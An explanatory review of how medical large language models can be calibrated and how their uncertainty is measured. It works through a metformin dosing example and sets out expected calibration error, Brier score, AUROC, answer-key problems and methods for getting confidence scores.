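# Calibration, Uncertainty and Knowledge Updating in Medical Large Language Models

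## What does it mean for a clinical language model to know what it does not know?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that generates text, and a clinical language model is an LLM used for medical work. The term covers both general-purpose chatbots and models trained further on medical text. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of reasoning in medical LLMs, uses it the same way. Both doctors and patients consult these systems. *Mind the Ambiguity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that around 31% of US adults in 2024 used an LLM for a first explanation of their symptoms instead of going straight to a professional.

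An LLM processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one (the most likely, or a random draw weighted by the probabilities), adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside the network. During training, an algorithm runs a large amount of text through the network and slightly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of each token that came next in the text. The model acquires medical knowledge as a by-product of learning to predict medical text. The weights contain no entry for a drug that someone could look up, and nothing that reliably dates a fact.

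Saying that a model "knows" a fact is shorthand for saying that its weights make the correct statement probable when a question calls for it. The weights reflect little or nothing written after the knowledge cutoff, the date when developers stopped collecting training text. The model would know what it does not know if something in its output, such as a number, a hedge or a refusal, changed reliably when its statement was wrong or when no correct statement was available.

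### One dosing question, four ways of not knowing

A doctor asks an LLM what dose of metformin, if any, to prescribe for a 60-year-old man with type 2 diabetes and weakened kidneys. Metformin is generally the first drug used to treat type 2 diabetes. The kidneys clear it from the body, and when they fail it can build up and contribute to lactic acidosis, a medical emergency.

The model may never have learned the dosing rule, which is unlikely for a drug as common as metformin but easy to imagine for a rare one. It then gives no particular answer a higher probability, or favours one that fits similar drugs, but in either case it still writes a fluent sentence.

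Or the model learned a rule that has since changed. Metformin used to be ruled out in the US for men with a serum creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function) of 1.5 mg/dL or more, and for women with 1.4 or more, according to The Medical Letter (2016). Creatinine alone tends to underestimate kidney function in some groups. In April 2016 the US drug regulator, the FDA (2016), required new labels that use eGFR, an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter blood, so that more patients with mild to moderate impairment could take the drug. Suppose the man's creatinine is 1.5. Under the old rule he would have to stop metformin, but at his age 1.5 corresponds to an eGFR of roughly 53, which doesn't rule out the drug today. If most of the relevant training text repeats the old rule, the model will probably answer that he should stop.

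The chart may also lack a finding. If nobody has measured the man's kidney function, neither a model nor a specialist can work out the dose from the chart. In a summary of the 2016 change for clinicians, Potts lists an eGFR at least once a year for everyone on metformin, so the sensible reply is to order the test.

Finally, medicine may have no settled answer. Suppose the man is already taking metformin and his eGFR drops to 40. The FDA advises against starting the drug at an eGFR between 30 and 45, but for patients already taking it whose eGFR falls below 45, it advises doctors to assess the benefits and risks of continuing. Two careful doctors could follow that advice and make different decisions.

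*The Evolution of Medical Uncertainty* (Fox, 1980) describes three kinds of uncertainty that the sociologist Renée Fox observed among medical students at Cornell in the 1950s: incomplete mastery of medical knowledge, the limits of that knowledge, and difficulty telling which of the two they were facing. One student described not being sure whether a failure was "your fault" or "the fault of the field". Whether a model knows what it does not know is largely a question about this third kind. Fox's scheme does not cover a student who missed a change in the rules, and so has incomplete mastery but feels no uncertainty.

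### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Machine-learning researchers usually sort uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more knowledge could remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or the case itself. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin toss and the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. A person might think both answers equally likely in each case, but a dictionary would settle only the meaning of the word.

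| What is wrong in the metformin case | Usual label | What would resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| The model never learned the rule | Epistemic | More training text, or the rule in the model's input |
| The model learned a rule that has since changed | Epistemic in origin, but with little visible uncertainty | Newer text, if someone notices the need |
| The chart has no kidney test | Aleatoric, until someone can ask or test | A blood test |
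| Medicine has no settled answer | Aleatoric for the model, partly epistemic for medicine | Research, or possibly nothing |

Only the top row fits neatly. The revised rule is the worst fit, and a widely used formula, which Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, discuss among several rival definitions, makes it easy to see why. Imagine many versions of a model, each with its own plausible weights θ, all answering question x with some answer y:

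$$H[p(y \mid x)] = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[p(y \mid x,\theta)]\big] + I(y;\theta \mid x)$$

H is entropy, a measure of how widely a set of probabilities is spread. The left side is the total uncertainty after averaging the versions' probabilities. On the right, the average spread within each version stands for aleatoric uncertainty, and I, the disagreement between versions, stands for epistemic uncertainty. If half the versions put 100% on "stop" and the other half put 100% on "continue", the total is 1 bit, all of it epistemic. If every version puts 50% on each, the total is also 1 bit, but all of it is aleatoric. If every version is trained on text from before 2016 and so puts 97% on "stop", the total falls to about 0.19 bits and the epistemic part falls to zero, even though the answer is wrong.

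Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the underlying problem with a coin. Repeated tosses give an increasingly certain estimate of the coin's bias, but only if nobody swaps the coin partway through. A label change is like swapping the coin, so training on more old text makes the model's probabilities sharper but no more current.

Researchers disagree about how to classify the uncertainty caused by the missing kidney test. Liu and colleagues class such gaps as aleatoric, or irreducible. Their example is a user who asks "Can I take ibuprofen for pain?" without mentioning age, illness or other drugs. The correct answer depends on those missing facts, however good the model is. Kirchhof and colleagues object that a chatbot can reduce this uncertainty by asking a follow-up question, and they prefer to call it underspecification uncertainty. Both groups agree on the practical point that more medical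 training cannot supply the result of a blood test that nobody took.

On questions medicine has not settled, what counts as chance changes as researchers learn more. Frost (2026), in *Navigating Medicine's Uncertainties*, gives the example of allopurinol, a gout drug. Severe hypersensitivity reactions to it once looked random, but researchers now associate them with a gene variant, HLA-B\*58:01, that raises the risk nearly a hundredfold. A genetic test can therefore remove much of the apparent randomness.

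Some researchers think the two-way split is no longer useful. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that the field uses two words for too many distinct quantities, and that the terms in the formula above can be very poor estimates of how much uncertainty more data would remove. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments, on a range of methods outside language modelling, in which estimates of the two kinds had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so the estimators were in effect measuring the same thing. The labels are still useful for discussing remedies, but numerical estimates of each kind are much less trustworthy.

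### Calibration, discrimination and spotting an unanswerable question

Psychologists call the capacity to monitor one's own knowledge metacognition. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) distinguishes two facets of it that people often conflate when they speak of "good confidence". Both concern a confidence score, a number from 0 to 1 that states the probability that an answer is correct. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy, so with perfect calibration, 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right. Discrimination, which the paper calls sensitivity, is how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its absolute level.

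A model can have good calibration without good discrimination, or the reverse. Suppose it answers 100 questions, gets 80 right, and reports 80% confidence in every answer. Its calibration is perfect, but its scores don't help find the 20 errors. If it instead reports 99% for the 80 right answers and 95% for the 20 wrong ones, a doctor who knew to distrust anything below 97% would catch every error, but one who took the 95% at face value would be wrong every time. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) found a similar split in real models. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, had the best discrimination in the comparison on clinical questions and some of the worst calibration.

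Both abilities assume that there is a right answer to find. Recognising that a question cannot be answered is a separate skill. If a model's score comes from probabilities over options A to D, which must add up to 100%, then deleting the correct option shifts its share to the wrong ones, and one of them may end up with a high score. A model could be well calibrated on thousands of ordinary exam questions without anyone discovering this problem, because every question had an answer. In *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*, Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025) found that all twelve models they tested tended to answer confidently when the correct option was missing. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 does much better but still misses many such questions. A model could also recognise unanswerable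 questions but be poorly calibrated on the rest, for example if it flagged every missing kidney test but put 99% on every answer it gave.

A model that detects a gap in its knowledge should abstain, either by declining to answer or by handing the question to a person. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) lists three situations in which a clinical system may need to say "I don't know": the evidence conflicts, key patient information is missing, or the question is outside the system's scope. A low confidence score can also trigger abstention, but a reason is more useful than a score alone, because the man's doctor can act on "no eGFR on file" but not on "40% sure". The superseded metformin rule triggers none of these checks, since the question is in scope, the chart is complete and the confidence score is high.

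### Confidence in an answer is not the probability of a disease

A model's confidence in its answer is easy to confuse with the pre-test probability, which doctors already use and which is the chance that a patient has a disease before a test result comes in. Suppose a breathless patient has a 40% chance of pneumonia, a 30% chance of heart failure and a 30% chance of a clot in the lung. A model asked for the most likely diagnosis can reasonably answer "pneumonia" with 95% confidence, because pneumonia is the most likely of the three. A reader who takes the 95% for the patient's chance of having pneumonia overestimates that chance by more than a factor of two. The confusion probably arises partly because the two numbers are directly related for a yes-or-no question. If the chance of pneumonia is 20%, the answer "no" has an 80% chance of being correct.

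The probability a model assigns to the next token is a third number, and it need not match either of the others. In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) gave two open models the records of 660 hospital patients and asked whether each patient had sepsis, an arrhythmia or heart failure. They then converted the models' scores for the "yes" and "no" options into a probability of disease. This probability fell between 0.323 and 0.337 for every patient, and on average it separated the sick from the well no better than chance. Yet for sepsis, which 43% of the patients had, the average gap between predicted and actual frequency was only 7 percentage points, compared with 9 for a conventional classifier that the team trained on the same records. A nearly constant probability can look well calibrated if it is close to the overall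 rate of the disease. These models are now old, but someone still has to show that a newer model's token probabilities track disease before anyone reads them that way.

Clinicians' own probability estimates are not a gold standard. In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (Rodman, Buckley and colleagues, 2023), 553 clinicians estimated the probability of pneumonia before testing in a case where the reference range was 25–42%. Their median estimate was 80%, compared with 72% for the LLM.

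### Why medicine makes this matter

Some medical errors do more harm than others, so the confidence a doctor needs depends on the decision. Suppose that wrongly continuing metformin is nine times as harmful as wrongly stopping it, and let p be the probability that continuing is safe. The expected harm is 9(1 − p) from continuing and p from stopping, so continuing is better only when p is above 0.9. If the two errors were equally harmful, the threshold would be 0.5. The ratio of nine is invented, but the reasoning matches Frost's advice to treat certainty as a threshold for action that depends on the risks of treating, of leaving the illness alone and of finding out more. If a model attaches 92% confidence to answers that are right 75% of the time, a doctor who relies on that figure will continue metformin when the true probability of safety is too low to justify it.

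Readers often cannot check a model's answer. Steyvers and Peters point out that people without expertise in a subject are worse at judging who else has it, and may go by surface features such as the length of an answer or the absence of hedging. An endocrinologist would probably spot the old metformin rule, but a patient asking the same question at home is unlikely to.

The right answer can also change over time. In 2020 researchers described 25 patients with VEXAS syndrome, an inflammatory disease caused by mutations in a single enzyme. Before then, Frost notes, many patients with it had met the criteria for some other disorder, so a model with a 2019 cutoff could give the best diagnosis available then and be wrong now. The answer also varies between patients, and an average can hide that. Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that a patient wants to know how reliable a test result is in her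 own case, and cares little how reliable the test is in general. A model's confidence might match its accuracy across all questions about metformin and still be far too high for people eligible only under the new rule.

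## How is calibration measured?

Calibration can only be measured over many answers. If a model gives a single answer 80% confidence and the answer is wrong, 80% may still have been a fair estimate. An evaluator therefore needs a set of questions, the model's answer and confidence score for each, and a judgment of whether each answer is right. The arithmetic is fairly easy, but judging the answers is harder, and in medicine wrong judgments can distort every number computed from them.

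### Reliability diagrams

To draw a reliability diagram, an evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. Each bin becomes a point on a graph, with average confidence along the bottom and the share of right answers up the side. If confidence matches accuracy, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence. *Calibrate* (2022) mentions an early example of this kind of grouping, a table from 1920 that sorted rain forecasts into ten bins.

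Two hypothetical models each answer 100 medical questions and get 85 right. Model A gives every answer 85% confidence. Model B gives 80 answers 95% confidence, and 72 of them (90%) are right. It gives the other 20 answers 60% confidence, and 13 of them (65%) are right. Model A's reliability diagram has a single point, on the diagonal. Model B's has one point slightly below the diagonal for the 95% answers and one slightly above it for the 60% answers.

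Those two points don't show that one represents four times as many answers as the other. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out this limitation in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, and many evaluators add a bar chart of the number of answers at each confidence level.

### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

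$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here n is the number of answers, M is the number of bins, |B_m| is the number of answers in bin m, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. Model A has an ECE of 0. Model B's is 0.8 × |0.90 − 0.95| + 0.2 × |0.65 − 0.60| = 0.05. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.05 for Model B.

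Model A has the lower ECE, but its scores are no help in finding mistakes. Suppose a clinic has time to check 20 of the 100 answers. With Model B, it would check the 20 marked 60% and find 7 of the 15 errors. With Model A, it could only pick 20 at random and would find 3 errors on average.

### The Brier score

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

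$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

The confidence in answer i is p_i, and y_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For Model A, each right answer adds (0.85 − 1)² = 0.0225 and each wrong one adds 0.85² = 0.7225, which gives an average of 0.1275. Model B's total is 12.00 over 100 answers, so its score is 0.120:

| Model B's answers | Number | Squared difference for each | Total |
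|---|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence, right | 72 | 0.0025 | 0.18 |
| 95% confidence, wrong | 8 | 0.9025 | 7.22 |
| 60% confidence, right | 13 | 0.1600 | 2.08 |
| 60% confidence, wrong | 7 | 0.3600 | 2.52 |

Model B now comes out ahead. A decomposition that Murphy published in 1973 shows why, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the steps. Group the answers by confidence score. Let group k hold a share w_k of the answers, with confidence p_k and accuracy q_k. The average squared difference within the group is

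$$q_k(1-p_k)^2 + (1-q_k)p_k^2 = (p_k-q_k)^2 + q_k(1-q_k)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so the group's score is lowest when p_k equals q_k. A model therefore can't improve its expected Brier score by misreporting its chance of being right. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. Averaging over the groups splits the whole score into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

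Reliability is the average squared calibration gap, so despite its name a smaller value is better:

$$\text{reliability} = \sum_k w_k(p_k-q_k)^2$$

Resolution measures how far each group's accuracy lies from the overall accuracy ȳ, and it is zero for a model that always gives the same score:

$$\text{resolution} = \sum_k w_k(q_k-\bar{y})^2$$

Uncertainty equals ȳ(1 − ȳ), so it depends only on overall accuracy.

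| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 0.1275 | 0.1275 |
| Model B | 0.0025 | 0.0100 | 0.1275 | 0.1200 |

Model B loses 0.0025 through miscalibration and gains four times as much by separating its stronger answers from its weaker ones.

Comparing the Brier scores of LLMs that differ in accuracy partly compares their accuracy, because of the uncertainty term. In weather forecasting, this term depends on the weather and is the same for every forecaster, but when the outcome is whether a model's own answer is right, it depends on the model's accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time and always states 95% confidence has a Brier score of 0.0475, far better than Model B's, even though its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong.

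The split is also exact only if the model uses a limited set of scores. When every score is different, each group holds one answer. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) shows that reliability then equals the whole Brier score and resolution equals uncertainty, so the split is uninformative. Evaluators can bin the scores first, but the result then describes the binned scores instead of the original ones.

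### AUROC

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures discrimination alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(p_{\text{right}} > p_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(p_{\text{right}} = p_{\text{wrong}})$$

Each model has 85 × 15 = 1,275 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. For Model A every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. For Model B, the right answer scores higher in 72 × 7 = 504 pairs, the wrong answer scores higher in 13 × 8 = 104, and the other 72 × 8 + 13 × 7 = 667 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (504 + 333.5) / 1,275, or about 0.66.

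AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If Model B's scores were 20% and 10% instead of 95% and 60%, its AUROC would still be 0.66, but the new scores would not be reliable estimates of the probability that an answer is correct.

It helps to report more than one measure, because two confidence scores can look similar on one and differ on another. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared the confidence that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, stated with the probability it gave to its answer letter on 2,522 US licensing exam questions. Their Brier scores were almost the same, at 0.10 and 0.09 respectively, but their AUROCs were 0.70 and 0.87. The model was right 89% of the time, so the stated confidence had no better a Brier score than a constant confidence of 89%, which would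 have scored about 0.098.

### Where ECE goes wrong

ECE depends on how the evaluator draws the bins. If all of Model B's answers go into one bin, the average confidence is 88% and the accuracy is 85%, so the ECE falls from 0.05 to 0.03. It falls because overconfidence in some answers partly cancels underconfidence in others. The errors can cancel completely, as in an example from *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024), where half the scores in a bin are 0.35, the other half are 0.65, and the true rate is 0.5. The binned gap is zero even though every score is off by 0.15.

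Small changes to the bins can matter too. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, and got drastically different diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 bins. They propose isotonic regression, which chooses the bins automatically by assuming that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no method can guarantee a good estimate of calibration error from a finite sample without some assumption.

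The binning problem is worse when LLMs state their confidence in words. Bentegeac and colleagues found that the nine models they tested stated scores above 80%, in multiples of five. With ten equal-width bins, most bins would then be empty, and a popular score like 90% would fall exactly on a boundary. Guo and colleagues' convention puts 90% in the lower bin, but a program that puts it in the upper bin would group it with 95%. Bentegeac and colleagues used adaptive bins, whose edges are set from the data.

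#### Upward bias in small samples

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model always says 90% and is right 90% of the time in the long run. On 100 questions it might get 87 or 93 right, and because ECE takes the absolute value, either result counts as a gap of 0.03. Chance errors in opposite directions can't offset each other. For a bin with n questions and true accuracy a, the average gap from chance alone is roughly

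$$\sqrt{\frac{2a(1-a)}{\pi n}}$$

With 100 questions in one bin, a perfectly calibrated model with 90% accuracy would show an average gap of about 0.024 between confidence and accuracy by chance. Splitting the questions into five bins of 20, each with a true accuracy near 90%, raises the average gap to about 0.05. A perfectly calibrated model that is right half the time would show a gap of about 0.04 from 100 questions in one bin, so the less accurate of two equally well-calibrated models tends to look worse.

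Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, confirmed the problem by simulation. They drew a million samples of 200 answers from a perfectly calibrated model, and the error measured with the usual 15 equal-width bins was systematically large. Wide bins can also understate the error of a badly calibrated model by hiding real gaps between confidence and accuracy. Bins with equal numbers of answers did better than equal-width bins, as did an estimator that subtracts the expected bias. The researchers also used ECE to choose among three methods of correcting the confidence of ten image classifiers. They chose the best method for three classifiers with standard ECE and for seven with their own version.

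Medical studies often have samples this small. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) computed ECE for 20 specialties, using 100 questions for each. Their averages by specialty ran from 0.041 to 0.141. Chance could account for much of the lowest figure but probably not the highest. Averaging across models or specialties doesn't remove the bias, because the bias pushes nearly every figure upward. Dimitriadis and colleagues build a useful check into their diagrams by simulating how far a perfectly calibrated model with the same scores would stray from the diagonal.

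#### Cancellation when specialties are pooled

Suppose a model gives 80% confidence on every question and is right 90% of the time in cardiology but 70% of the time in preventive medicine. Each specialty has an ECE of 0.10, but pooling equal numbers of questions from both gives an ECE of zero. With the same bins, a pooled ECE can never be higher than the weighted average of the separate ECEs, so pooling can hide miscalibration but not exaggerate it. Pooling can also hide differences in calibration between groups of patients.

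*Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, a study of tissue images from several centres, avoids this by computing calibration for each held-out set of images and then averaging the results. However, smaller groups bring back the small-sample bias. With Boie and colleagues' 2,000 questions in one bin, a perfectly calibrated model that is 90% accurate would show a gap of about 0.005, compared with 0.024 for a single specialty. An evaluator who wants trustworthy figures for each specialty mostly needs more questions.

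### An ECE of 0.10 does not mean one confident error in ten

Boie and colleagues write that an ECE of 0.10 translates into "confidently wrong" recommendations in "at least one in ten decisions". This is a natural reading, but it is wrong. ECE measures the gap between two percentages and doesn't count errors. Each model in this table always gives the same score:

| Stated confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Errors per 100 answers | Errors at 90% confidence or more |
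|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 50% | 0.10 | 50 | 0 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.10 | 20 | 20 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 | 10 | 10 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The first model is never wrong, and the second is wrong half the time but never when it is confident. The last has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but ten of every hundred answers it gives with 90% confidence are still wrong.

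The claim is partly true. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its accuracy equals its average confidence minus its ECE. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so with an ECE of 0.10 at least one answer in ten must be wrong. But those errors could occur at any level of confidence. To find the rate of confident errors, an evaluator has to choose a confidence threshold and count the wrong answers above it. With a threshold of 90%, Model B's rate is 8 in 100.

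### Who decides which answers are right?

All of these formulas assume that answers have been correctly marked right or wrong. Marking can go wrong even on multiple-choice exams, where a program only has to compare the model's letter with the key. In *Medmarks*, a suite of 30 medical benchmarks, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) found that models lost marks for correct answers in an unexpected format. Smaller models strayed from the format most often, but even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt asked for something concise. Correct answers marked wrong this way then count as errors, often confident ones.

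The confidence score and the correctness judgment may also be based on different parts of an answer. Testoni and Calixto computed uncertainty over a model's whole long-form answer but judged correctness by the option letter alone, so a correct letter after a faulty explanation counted as fully correct.

#### Errors in the answer key

Some exam questions can't be answered, and some answer keys contain mistakes. A physician working with Warner and colleagues found questions in MedQA, a widely used set of licensing exam questions, that depend on a missing photograph. In another set, MedMCQA, a question about a blade angle has only the options "A", "B", "C" and "D". In *FindTheFlaws* (2025), two practising clinicians answered 319 MedQA questions, most of which GPT-4 had got wrong according to the key. Each clinician agreed with the key only a little more than half the time, and on 97 questions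 neither did. The disagreements may be due to hard questions, errors in the key, or differences between the clinicians' UK training and the US exam. The rate of disagreement is probably much lower across the whole exam, because the sample was deliberately difficult.

Even a few errors in an answer key can make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. For example, a model may be right 95% of the time and state 95% confidence. If the key is wrong on a random 5% of questions, the model will score about 90% and look five points overconfident, unless it happens to make the same mistakes as the key. Nearly half of its apparent errors will be mistakes in the key. This share is higher for better models because they make fewer real errors. One remedy is to have people review the questions, as *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024) did for MedQA. Raters judged whether each question lacked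 information before they saw the official answer, and the team then recalculated accuracy without the flawed questions.

#### Free text, clinicians and LLM judges

Patients and doctors don't usually ask multiple-choice questions, but free-text answers are much harder to mark. Two correct answers may share few words. An answer may also name the right drug but the wrong dose, and it isn't obvious whether a single confidence score should cover the drug, the dose or both. ECE and AUROC are calculated from answers marked either correct or incorrect, so evaluators have to decide how much of an answer must be right for it to count as correct.

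Clinicians can judge whether an answer is correct with the whole case in view, but they are expensive, and marking only a small sample biases ECE upward. They may also disagree, so a study needs several graders and a rule for settling disputes. Many evaluators instead use an LLM to grade the model's response against a reference answer, given the question. This is cheap, and the LLM can recognise a paraphrase of the reference answer.

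A lenient judge can make an overconfident model look well calibrated. If a model says 90% and is right 80% of the time, a judge that passes half the wrong answers will raise the model's measured accuracy to 90%. Warner and colleagues found that one candidate judge, Gemini 3 Flash, was far too lenient when it gave numerical scores. They compared candidates in blind tests with human graders and used two judges for most tasks.

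*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) examines how marking errors affect AUROC. Random errors move it toward 0.5 without favouring any confidence method. Errors that correlate with the confidence score are worse, because they can change which method ranks first. The paper's main example is answer length. Multiplying token probabilities gives long answers lower confidence, and some measures of word overlap with the reference also give them lower marks. Under those measures, counting an answer's words or characters seemed competitive at detecting errors, but it came last when LLMs did the marking.

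LLM judges agreed best with human graders across 450 answers that people had also marked. Santilli and colleagues still advise checking a judge against people before using it on a new task. They also warn that the judge's errors may match those in the confidence score if the same LLM produces both. A judge's verdict can also change from one run to the next. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) says most earlier work ignored this source of noise, and it averages over several versions of the judge.

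A judge also needs a good reference answer. An LLM wrote the original reference answers for *ClinicalBench* (2026), a set of questions about hospital records. The project sorted 120 questions by quality, keeping 45 unchanged, marking 55 for a corrected reference answer, and marking 20 for replacement. Warner and colleagues report that some newer models can correct poor reference answers. A judge that sticks to the reference will mark such a correction as an error.

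#### When experts disagree

If seven of ten specialists choose the same treatment for a case, that treatment is usually treated as the correct answer. A model that chooses it with 70% confidence matches the share of experts who chose it. But over many such cases, the model is scored as right 100% of the time at 70% confidence, so its ECE is 0.30. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) argues for this reason that majority labels are a bad standard for calibration.

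Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, show that adjusting a model's confidence to fit majority labels can worsen its calibration when opinion is divided. They did this to a classifier on an artificial dataset in which one group of cases had a 70–30 split of opinion. Its ECE fell from 3.25% to 1.11% against the majority labels, but rose from 6.26% to 9.64% against labels drawn in proportion to the split.

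However, the share of experts who choose an answer isn't necessarily the probability that the answer is correct. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) points out that if judges make independent mistakes and most of them get a question right, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be correct. A 70% vote would then greatly understate how confident we should be in the answer. I think both arguments hold, but for different questions.

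For the man on metformin whose eGFR has dropped to 40, the guidance leaves the decision to doctors' judgement, so the split among careful doctors is a sensible target. Whether the label rules out the drug at a given eGFR is a matter of fact that doesn't depend on doctors' opinions.

Some tests account for disagreement among experts in their scoring. SCT-Public, one of the benchmarks in *Medmarks*, has 750 questions about how a new finding should change a clinical judgement. The experts' most common answer earns full credit, and other answers earn less, depending on how many experts chose them. This is fairer to reasonable minority answers, but ECE and AUROC need each answer to be marked either right or wrong.

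#### When the key is out of date

Every answer key reflects medical knowledge as of a particular date. PubHealthBench, another benchmark in the suite, has 8,850 questions based on UK government health guidance that its developers collected on 8 January 2025. If the guidance changes, the key will still contain answers based on the old version until somebody revises it.

An outdated answer key can reverse calibration results. Suppose an exam from 2015 includes the 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.5, and the answer key has him stopping metformin. A model that learned only the old rule and answers "stop" with 97% confidence is marked correct and looks well calibrated, while a model that learned the 2016 label and answers "continue" with the same confidence is marked confidently wrong. Changing the bins or formula can't reveal this problem, so evaluators need to record the date and source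 of each answer in the key and recheck it when the source changes.

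## How is a confidence score obtained from a language model?

An LLM's answer does not come with a confidence score, so users have to derive one from the probabilities the model computed while writing, a number it gives when asked, the variation in its answers over several attempts, the activity inside the network, or the wording of its reasoning. Asking for a number requires only a chat window, but reading the network's internal activity usually requires running the model on one's own computers.

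| Method | What it needs | Cost beyond a single answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | An interface that returns them | Almost none |
| Stated confidence | Only the text of the reply | A few tokens, or a second request |
| Agreement among repeated answers | Only the text of the replies | Usually 10 to 20 answers instead of one |
| Semantic entropy | The replies and a way to tell whether two of them mean the same | The repeated answers plus the comparisons |
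| Classifier on internal activations | The model's weights and a set of training examples | Almost none after training |
| Features of the written reasoning | The full reasoning and, usually, questions with known answers | Almost none after training |

### Token probabilities

On a multiple-choice question, the answer is a single token, such as "A". If the model assigned the four letters probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04 and then wrote "A", its confidence score is 0.70. The score takes almost no extra computation, because the model computes these probabilities anyway.

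Free text is harder to score because the answer is spread over many tokens. If a model writes a 20-token recommendation in which the dose has a probability of 0.40 and each of the other 19 tokens has 0.99, the average is 0.96, which is far too high for the doubtful dose. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.33, but this method also penalises long answers. The problem occurs even in short replies. Bentegeac and colleagues had models fill in a fixed sentence with a letter and a confidence level, so most of the tokens in each reply were set wording with no bearing on the medicine. For Llama 3.1-70b, the letter's probability had an AUROC of 0.84, while perplexity, which combines the probabilities of all the tokens in the reply, had 0.77.

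A model that reasons in writing has usually named its answer before it writes the letter, so the letter can get a probability near 100% even if the reasoning was shaky. Averaging probabilities over the whole text doesn't solve this. On mathematics problems, *Probability Is Not Enough* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found average calibration errors of 33% to 42% for scores computed over the full reasoning. The error was 13% when the score instead counted the tokens at which two models' predictions strongly disagreed. Medical reasoning may behave differently, but Testoni and Calixto also got more reliable scores on clinical questions when they used only the final answer's tokens rather than the reasoning as well.

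#### Why instruction tuning distorts the probabilities

The first stage of training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Like the Brier score, this penalty is strictly proper, so its average is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token follows. Developers then tune the model to follow instructions, usually in part by rewarding answers that people or automated graders prefer. If "A" is the right answer to 70% of a certain kind of question, and the model cannot distinguish those questions from the rest, always answering "A" earns more reward on average than answering "A" 70% of the time. This stage therefore pushes the probability of "A" toward 100%.

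The probabilities that Bentegeac and colleagues recorded fit this account. The typical probability of the chosen letter was between 93% and 100% for all nine models, although their accuracy ranged from 57% to 89%. The study didn't include the same models before tuning, so we can't tell from it how much of the gap tuning caused. BaseCal, a proposed remedy, uses a model's untuned version to correct the tuned one. In Li and colleagues' mathematics tests, its average calibration error was 39%, not much better than the 42% from averaging the tuned model's token probabilities.

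#### When the provider hides them

Many users never see token probabilities. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini in May 2024 because neither company's interface returned these probabilities. GPT-4's interface did not return them either when Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) ran the experiments in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, but it did by the time the paper came out. A hospital that builds a safety check on token probabilities therefore depends on a feature that its supplier can withdraw, and needs to confirm that its exact model version still offers it.

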